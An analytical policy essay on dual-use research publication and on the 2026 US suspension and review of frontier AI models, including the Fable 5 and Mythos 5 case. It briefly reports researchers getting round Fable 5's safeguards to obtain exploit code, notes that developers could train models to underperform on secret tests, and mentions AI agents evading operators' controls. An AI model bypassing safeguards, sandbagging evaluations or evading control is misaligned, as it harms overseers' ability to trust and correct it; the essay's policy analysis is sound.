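Another way to limit errors needs no communication. A laboratory's decision to publish makes a difference only if all the others have decided against it, so the laboratory should estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that all the others think it would be harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people in a simple case, where good and bad releases are equally likely and the errors are as large as the real variation in value. With two deciders, each should act only if its estimate is more than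 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four the threshold rises to 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real paper, but deciders can still require a larger expected benefit when more people could have released the same thing.

In the remaining approach, people keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They can follow an existing law or custom, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't hold one, act on how they think it would go. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, but people are unlikely to adopt that rule.

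Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to people able to release the information or technology could be skewed, because those who thought release was a bad idea may never have developed that ability. Millions of people without a vote may also bear the consequences.

They also raise an objection from history. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, so a rule of conformity would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the rule would have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, uses this concession against them. They answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. Scholars of earlier centuries may also have deferred too much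 to authority, so the curse may have moved them closer to the right balance, whereas science now rewards people for being first. As with Sunstein's record of harmless speech, the good record of people like Ellsberg is weak evidence about releases that could start a pandemic.

### The 1918 influenza paper

In 2005, *Science* was about to publish a paper on reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed 50 to 100 million people. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, had consulted three senior federal health officials, including the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and all three thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. At the last minute, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the government's biosecurity advisory board examine the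 paper too. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* reports that such late concerns nearly stopped publication.

The board voted unanimously in favour. Kennedy then wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. He relied on a federal policy that research should be published unless the government has classified it.

Evans and colleagues treat this as proof that an influential editor would publish despite an expert warning of grave danger. That is a little unfair, since the board never gave that warning and Kennedy had already heard from three officials. But those officials may not have been entirely impartial, because government scientists had done the work, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) note in *Restricted Science*. The weakness in Kennedy's position is that he committed himself to publishing without knowing what reasons the board might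 have given, which could have included information he had never seen. An editor can agree to hear a late objection and still keep the final decision.

The board's approval wasn't conclusive either, as its later reversal over the H5N1 papers shows. A reviewer should give more weight to an adviser's reasons than to the vote.

### The horsepox paper

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by a Canadian team that had synthesised horsepox, a close relative of the smallpox virus. Horsepox doesn't infect people. But Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accept that any method for assembling it could also be used for smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. (This is the virologist David Evans, not the Evans who wrote with Selgelid and Simpson.)

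A couple of other journals had declined the paper, and at least one mentioned biosecurity, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). At *PLOS ONE*, a panel of about seven people discussed it by email for a couple of weeks and approved it without consulting outside security experts. The panel's chairman, the poxvirus expert Grant McFadden, thought the technical advance was fairly minor. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist, disagreed and said the paper contained things he wouldn't have known how to do.

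In CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, David Evans defended the paper by saying that many scientists could do the work without a blueprint. Noyce and Evans also wrote that the work requires advanced training, inside knowledge and facilities that few people have. Both claims may be true, but the paper could still have added to the risk from skilled people in neighbouring fields, and Endy's remark suggests that it did.

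Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, points out that a paper refused by several journals can still be published by another. If an author can try ten journals and each has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous paper, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Journals could reduce this risk by requiring authors to disclose earlier refusals on security grounds. An editor who knew of two refusals would have reason to look for something the panel had missed.

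Even a review before publication might come too late. NPR reports that a patent application would have made the horsepox work public anyway, and a determined author can post a paper online. Inglesby therefore wants experiments reviewed before they start or receive funding.

The horsepox case supports him, because an early reviewer might have found a safer alternative, a natural sample of the virus held by the CDC. David Evans knew about the sample but didn't pursue it, partly because he feared that old restrictions on it might prevent Tonix, the company paying for the work, from selling a vaccine based on it. The head of Tonix told NPR that he hadn't known a sample was available, and wouldn't have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had. An approved vaccine could also have earned the company a voucher for faster review of another drug, which it could have sold for perhaps hundreds of millions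 of dollars.

Early review helps, however, only if reviewers consider the right danger. The university's biosafety officers approved the work, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at the authors' request. Yet Inglesby quotes David Evans as saying that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the project. Biosafety officers usually consider whether an accident could infect staff or neighbours, but the main danger here was what people elsewhere might learn from the paper. Kraemer and Gostin propose that institutions review dual-use research through committees modelled on those for biosafety, which would help only if the committees also considered that danger. Even then, local committees would not fully remove the curse, because a scientist refused at one university might do the work at another.

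### Cost-benefit reasoning as an excuse for censorship

Evans and colleagues think governments can be justified in censoring research that could cause a catastrophe. But they warn that a bare comparison of costs and benefits can become an "alibi for authoritarianism". Repressive governments routinely say that the speech they suppress is dangerous. If the only test is whether an agency believes a paper's expected harm exceeds its benefit, the agency can count political trouble as harm and estimate that harm itself. Evans and colleagues cite the example of American environmental officials who tried to suppress climate data in 2003.

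A test that depends on an agency's judgment also deters harmless work, because researchers can't predict what the agency will decide. Giving scientific freedom extra weight wouldn't solve this, in their view, if officials still set that weight case by case. A fixed multiplier, such as requiring benefits ten times the costs, would be more predictable, but officials would still control the estimates of both.

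The main institutional proposal is to separate the reviewers from the agencies whose interests are at stake. The biosecurity advisory board lacked this separation, because NIH coordinated it and could shape its membership while also funding research like the H5N1 experiments. In 2014, as concern about such research was growing, NIH dismissed the board's original members. Members with fixed terms that a funder couldn't cut short would have less reason to please it. But they might still fear being blamed for a disaster, so independence is a better remedy for political pressure than for excessive caution.

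Evans and colleagues also want stricter tests for more intrusive restraints. Before suppressing a paper, an agency would have to show that it was protecting a compelling interest, such as preventing a pandemic, and that a less restrictive measure would not be enough. They would limit the dangers an agency can count, using Scanlon's distinction between giving people the means to do harm and persuading them of an opinion. An agency could then cite the risk of a pandemic but not the risk that a paper would strengthen a protest movement.

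Restraint can protect people against a specific danger and end when that danger has mostly passed. In a case from 2014, researchers discovered a botulinum toxin that no antitoxin was known to neutralise, and agreed to withhold its genetic sequence until there was an effective one. They published the sequence in June 2015, after finding that an existing antitoxin worked.

These rules limit how officials can misuse a cost-benefit comparison, but they don't remove the need for one. To decide whether redaction is enough or release should be refused, someone still has to estimate how much risk would remain after redaction.

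### The safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland*

American courts developed rules for official reviewers in cases about film censorship. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. A state court convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film without submitting it, although Maryland conceded that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction because an exhibitor whose film the board rejected had to go to court and persuade a judge to allow it, with no guarantee of a quick decision.

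Under the Court's conditions for film licensing, the censor must, within a short, fixed period, either approve a film or go to court to prove that the law doesn't protect it. The court must then decide promptly. Justice Brennan reasoned that a censor's business is to censor, so he may be less responsive than a court to the interest in free expression. His reasoning resembles the argument about the official who is blamed for harm but gets little credit for benefits.

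Without a deadline, delay has the same effect as refusal, and the official never has to justify it. NIH's long hold on pathogen research had this effect. The *Freedman* rule sets a deadline by which the official must act or let the release go ahead.

A rule that allows release when the reviewer misses a deadline is harder to apply when the release is irreversible. If an overworked film board misses its deadline, the worst result is usually that people see a film it would have banned. If an agency misses the deadline for a pathogen method, the method becomes public and can't be withdrawn. A government could let a judge grant one short extension when the agency has specific evidence of danger and says how it will use the extra time. This would keep most of the pressure on the agency to decide promptly without making a missed deadline catastrophic.

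The burden of proof should also change. An agency can almost never prove that a paper will cause an epidemic, so requiring such proof would allow nearly everything to be published. It would be better to require the agency to show that the added risk probably exceeds the break-even probability. If some of the evidence is secret, the author may not be allowed to see it, so the judge could appoint independent experts with security clearance to test it.

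The *Freedman* rules bind only governments. They are relevant to official reviews of AI models, such as those in the United States in 2026, to the extent that the First Amendment covers the models. Journals and companies can refuse to publish for any lawful reason, but they could still adopt similar rules by setting a date for each decision, giving written reasons, and letting someone who took no part in the original decision hear an appeal.

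## How the United States reviewed and suspended AI models in 2026

The United States had no settled procedure for reviewing AI models when it began to restrict them in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary review. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models that Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Users regained access after 19 days.

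### The voluntary review

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government such a model for up to 30 days and could help officials choose "trusted partners" for early access.

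The developer shares the model with those partners only after the 30 days, so defenders have to wait too. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had since 2024 voluntarily let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same.

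### From launch to suspension and back

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the programme that had given defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

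Researchers at Amazon then got round some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

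The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, it disabled both models for all customers that day.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he mentioned "significant progress" in talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a second letter, on 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access the next day.

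### How much risk did Fable 5 add?

Anthropic's main argument against the suspension was that attackers could use other models instead. It reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. If this is right, attackers gained almost nothing new from the reported findings, and no order to Anthropic could have stopped someone from getting the same findings with a Chinese model.

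The government had to consider more than what Amazon's researchers obtained, because a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards might be a sign of a larger one. Those safeguards were all that kept the public from a model that Anthropic itself considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled humans.

Amazon's discovery of a small gap is stronger evidence of a serious one if people rarely find small gaps in good safeguards. Suppose officials initially put the chance of a serious gap at 5%, and researchers would find a small gap within days in 90% of cases where a serious one exists. If they would also find a small gap in 60% of cases where no serious one exists, Amazon's discovery raises the chance of a serious gap to about 7%. If they would do so in only 10% of those cases, it raises the chance to about 32%.

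Anthropic's evidence points towards the lower figure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind. It also reported that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before launch without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it launched the model knowing that somebody would probably find such a method eventually.

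The case for restricting Mythos 5 must have been different, because a way around Fable 5's safeguards does not matter for a model that lacks most of them. The department may have worried that an approved partner would let the model reach someone else. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions an evaluation of "diversion risks", which fits that explanation. But Mythos 5 had few users, all known to Anthropic, so officials could have checked them individually.

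### What users and defenders lost

Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers could have depended on it yet. Anthropic's other models stayed online, and most people could return to whatever they had used the week before. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure probably includes everyone who could have used it. Users lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, for 19 days.

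If a million people each valued that difference at $2 a day, the suspension would cost them $38 million. Assuming a serious attack using Fable 5 would do $10 billion of harm, the suspension was worthwhile if it lowered the probability of such an attack by more than 0.38 percentage points. If customers who suddenly lost a supplier also spent $100 million on backup arrangements, the break-even reduction would rise to about 1.4 percentage points. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks customers such as banks and health systems did learn that they could suddenly lose a supplier, so the cost of backup arrangements may well have been larger than the direct cost to users.

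Defenders had more at stake because Mythos 5 was built for their work. Axios reported that losing access had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. Some Glasswing partners may have been able to return to the older Mythos Preview, because the directive named only the two new models. Foreign partners probably waited longest, because when the licence requirement ended on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still discussing access for the others.

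### Did the government have to act that evening?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model at any time, which usually favours keeping it online during an investigation, but the suspension was also reversible, so reversibility doesn't settle the matter. Because both choices can be reversed, a reviewer can decide one day at a time. On the figures above, another day offline costs users $2 million, which is justified if another day online would raise the risk of the $10 billion attack by more than 0.02 percentage points.

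Two losses are harder to reverse. An attacker keeps any flaws that Fable 5 has already found, which is a reason to act quickly. Customers also remain less confident in the model after it comes back, so there is a reason to give notice first. Officials could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the weakness and suspended the model if the company failed. To justify acting within hours, the government would need evidence that somebody was about to use the weakness to cause serious harm, and it has published none.

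It also had narrower options:

| Restraint | Effect on the reported weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend both models | Removes it | All users and defenders |
| Suspend Fable 5 only | Removes it | Fable 5's users |
| Send all code-related requests to an older model | Removes most of it | Programmers and security staff |
| Set a deadline for a repair | Nothing until the repair is ready | Few people, unless someone attacks first |

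The second option addresses the reported weakness as well as the first and has smaller drawbacks. The third would have let people keep using Fable 5 for everything else. Anthropic's eventual repair is similar but affects fewer requests. A new filter detects the kind of request in Amazon's report, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Restricting access by nationality is the hardest part of the letter to defend on expected harm. Its terms would have allowed American criminals to keep using the models but barred a French hospital's security team. Developers can block a country's internet addresses far more easily than check passports, so an order limited to a few hostile countries might have let most users keep their access. Determined attackers can evade such blocks, but they might also have lied about their nationality.

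### What was learned in 19 days

Anthropic had already claimed on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could match what the company had seen. Over the next two weeks, it reviewed the report with officials and Amazon, tested more models and trained the new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the suspension, so its opinion of the old safeguards would be strong evidence against the order, but only Anthropic's summary of that opinion is public.

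The comparison with other models, which was the most useful evidence about added risk, therefore took very little time. The repair took most of the remaining time. Government pressure may have sped it up, as deadlines seem to make software makers finish repairs faster, and officials had good reason to test the repair before trusting it.

The filter added as a repair also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic is right that the behaviour was routine defensive work that other models do freely, the filter removes very little risk and will inconvenience users long after the suspension.

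Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a weakness by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first score roughly measures the added risk. If officials had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they might have judged Amazon's report in a day or two. Someone other than the developers would need to do the scoring, since a low score lets developers keep selling.

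### The government's case

The government could reasonably act without proof. The warning came from Amazon, which works with Anthropic and knows a lot about computer security. The only detailed reassurance came from Anthropic, which would lose money if the model went offline. If officials had intercepted messages from a foreign agency planning to use Fable 5, publishing the messages would have revealed how officials got them. Even explaining only the weakness might have taught others to exploit it.

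Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. A congresswoman asked him about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He also said that the law didn't require a review by other agencies for a letter of this kind.

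Secret evidence would explain why the government told the public nothing, but it explains less well why Anthropic, which had to fix the problem, at first received only verbal evidence. Four members of the House, two from each party, offered to hear the reasons in a classified meeting. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) asked three questions that officials could have answered without revealing a source: whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had tested those models to the same standard, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

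If the government knew of a much greater danger than the weakness in Amazon's report, a filter aimed at that weakness would not have removed the greater danger. People outside the talks cannot tell whether the reported weakness was officials' main concern or whether something else in the negotiations, such as Anthropic's promise of earlier access to future models, persuaded them to end the suspension.

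EFF suspects that the export controls may have been another punishment for Anthropic, though it allows that they may just have been a misguided security measure. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic spying, and a court had temporarily blocked the sanctions. In the same month as the export controls, the government also held back an OpenAI model, although it had no such quarrel with OpenAI, which counts somewhat against punishment as the motive. But the government sent OpenAI a request, whereas it sent Anthropic an order with penalties attached.

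### Is using a model an "export"?

The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which gives it power over technology that leaves the country. The law also covers "deemed exports", in which somebody inside the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's prompt is either kind of export, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

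The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the program's source code. The department's argument is much stronger when applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

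The rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence agencies and a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to everyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident. He also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and the four House members asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and given the public notice that this power requires. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to model access unprecedented.

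On these arguments, the department probably exceeded its powers by applying the order to ordinary users. That doesn't show the order was harmful, because an official can do something useful without authority. But Congress usually attaches conditions to a power to limit mistakes, and an official who stretches an unrelated power avoids those conditions.

### Was it a prior restraint?

Whether the directive was legally a prior restraint on speech depends on whether a model or its answers count as expression. EFF says they do. The government could reply that its concern was what the model could do to computers, not the ideas in its answers.

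If the First Amendment applies, the order would be very hard to defend. Anthropic had to apply for permission "until further notice". Officials published no standard for granting it and had no deadline for deciding, and anyone who objected had to go to court. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court rejected a film licensing system with similar defects.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that access to the models isn't an export and that their outputs are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from some government controls. The licence requirement ended a week later, which may have left the court little to decide. Export control law also exempts the department from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency's decisions in court, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Some judicial review was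 available in principle, but it was too slow to limit a 19-day suspension.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, under pressure from the administration. De Mooy writes that this restricted stage lasted two weeks and included roughly 100 approved organisations.

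This restraint had advantages over the suspension. It interrupted nobody's work, because no customer was using the model yet, and it gave some defenders a head start. But two weeks is a short time to fix flaws. Maintainers repaired about three a day of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, and at that rate they would fix around 40 in two weeks.

It also was not based on any published rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted in July that the government had not released the procedures or definitions for its voluntary review. An organisation left off the list could not know what it had to change to get on it.

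### The framework of August

The agencies finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share those models with other governments.

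The review is voluntary under the order, and Just Security argues that a compulsory one would need authority from Congress. In practice, the June suspension has made it harder for developers to refuse. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, which seems right given the suspension. Developers therefore face much of the burden of a licence without the published standards and appeals that usually come with one.

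The framework, at least as the order describes it, also measures the wrong thing. Its threshold is based on a model's cyber capability, not on how much the model's release would add to what attackers can already get. The tenth model to cross the threshold might add almost nothing, yet it would face the same review as the first, which could add a great deal. The order also covers only cyberattacks, so a model that might help someone start an epidemic could fall outside it.

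A 30-day review is worth the delay if it catches something serious, but defenders lose part of their lead while it runs. If open models match closed ones after four to seven months, 30 days is between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. Officials could reduce the loss by letting a few defenders start work during the review.

Some secrecy is justified, because developers who knew the exact test could train a model to underperform on it, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. De Mooy accepts this, but points out that export rules have long used simple, public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's methods stayed classified. She wants officials to publish which kinds of capability trigger a review, how long a review can last, its possible outcomes, and how to appeal, none of which would help an attacker much.

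She also wants a developer to be able to predict, before training finishes, whether a model will need review. Earlier proposals based this on the computation used in training, which is easy to measure in advance. But a developer can stay under a computation limit and then make the model much more capable with cheap additional training, so she would use the limit only to decide which models to examine.

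The secrecy probably hurts small firms most. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. If preparing for a review costs $1 million, that is 0.01% of yearly revenue for a firm that earns $10 billion and 5% for one that earns $20 million. Most small firms will never train a model powerful enough to be covered, but they can't be sure without seeing the threshold, and investors may not believe their assurances.

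The treatment of open models matters even more, because nobody can withdraw them after release. If the framework exempts them, it will cover only the releases that a developer could withdraw. American officials can't review Chinese open models in any case, and a month's delay could ruin a volunteer project, which are good reasons to exempt small or weak open models. But a month of testing before publication is worth more for an open model at the frontier than for any hosted model.

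### Developments since October

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). By 16 October, it had begun work on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The testing centre, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency have also issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that evade their operators' controls during training or testing (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

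On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. They also promised internal controls meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls address accidents, which the June directive did not address, but do little about people who misuse a model that works as intended.

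The American AI Security Act, a bill that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November, would go further by requiring developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that could be extended once by 30 days. Reviewers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

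The bill would fix the weakest parts of the current system by giving it a legal basis and a time limit and by covering a wider range of dangers. Its automatic release provision is a sensible check on slow officials when the model is hosted, because they could still seek a suspension later. Open weights can't be recalled, so for those Congress would do better to make the NSA ask a judge for more time.
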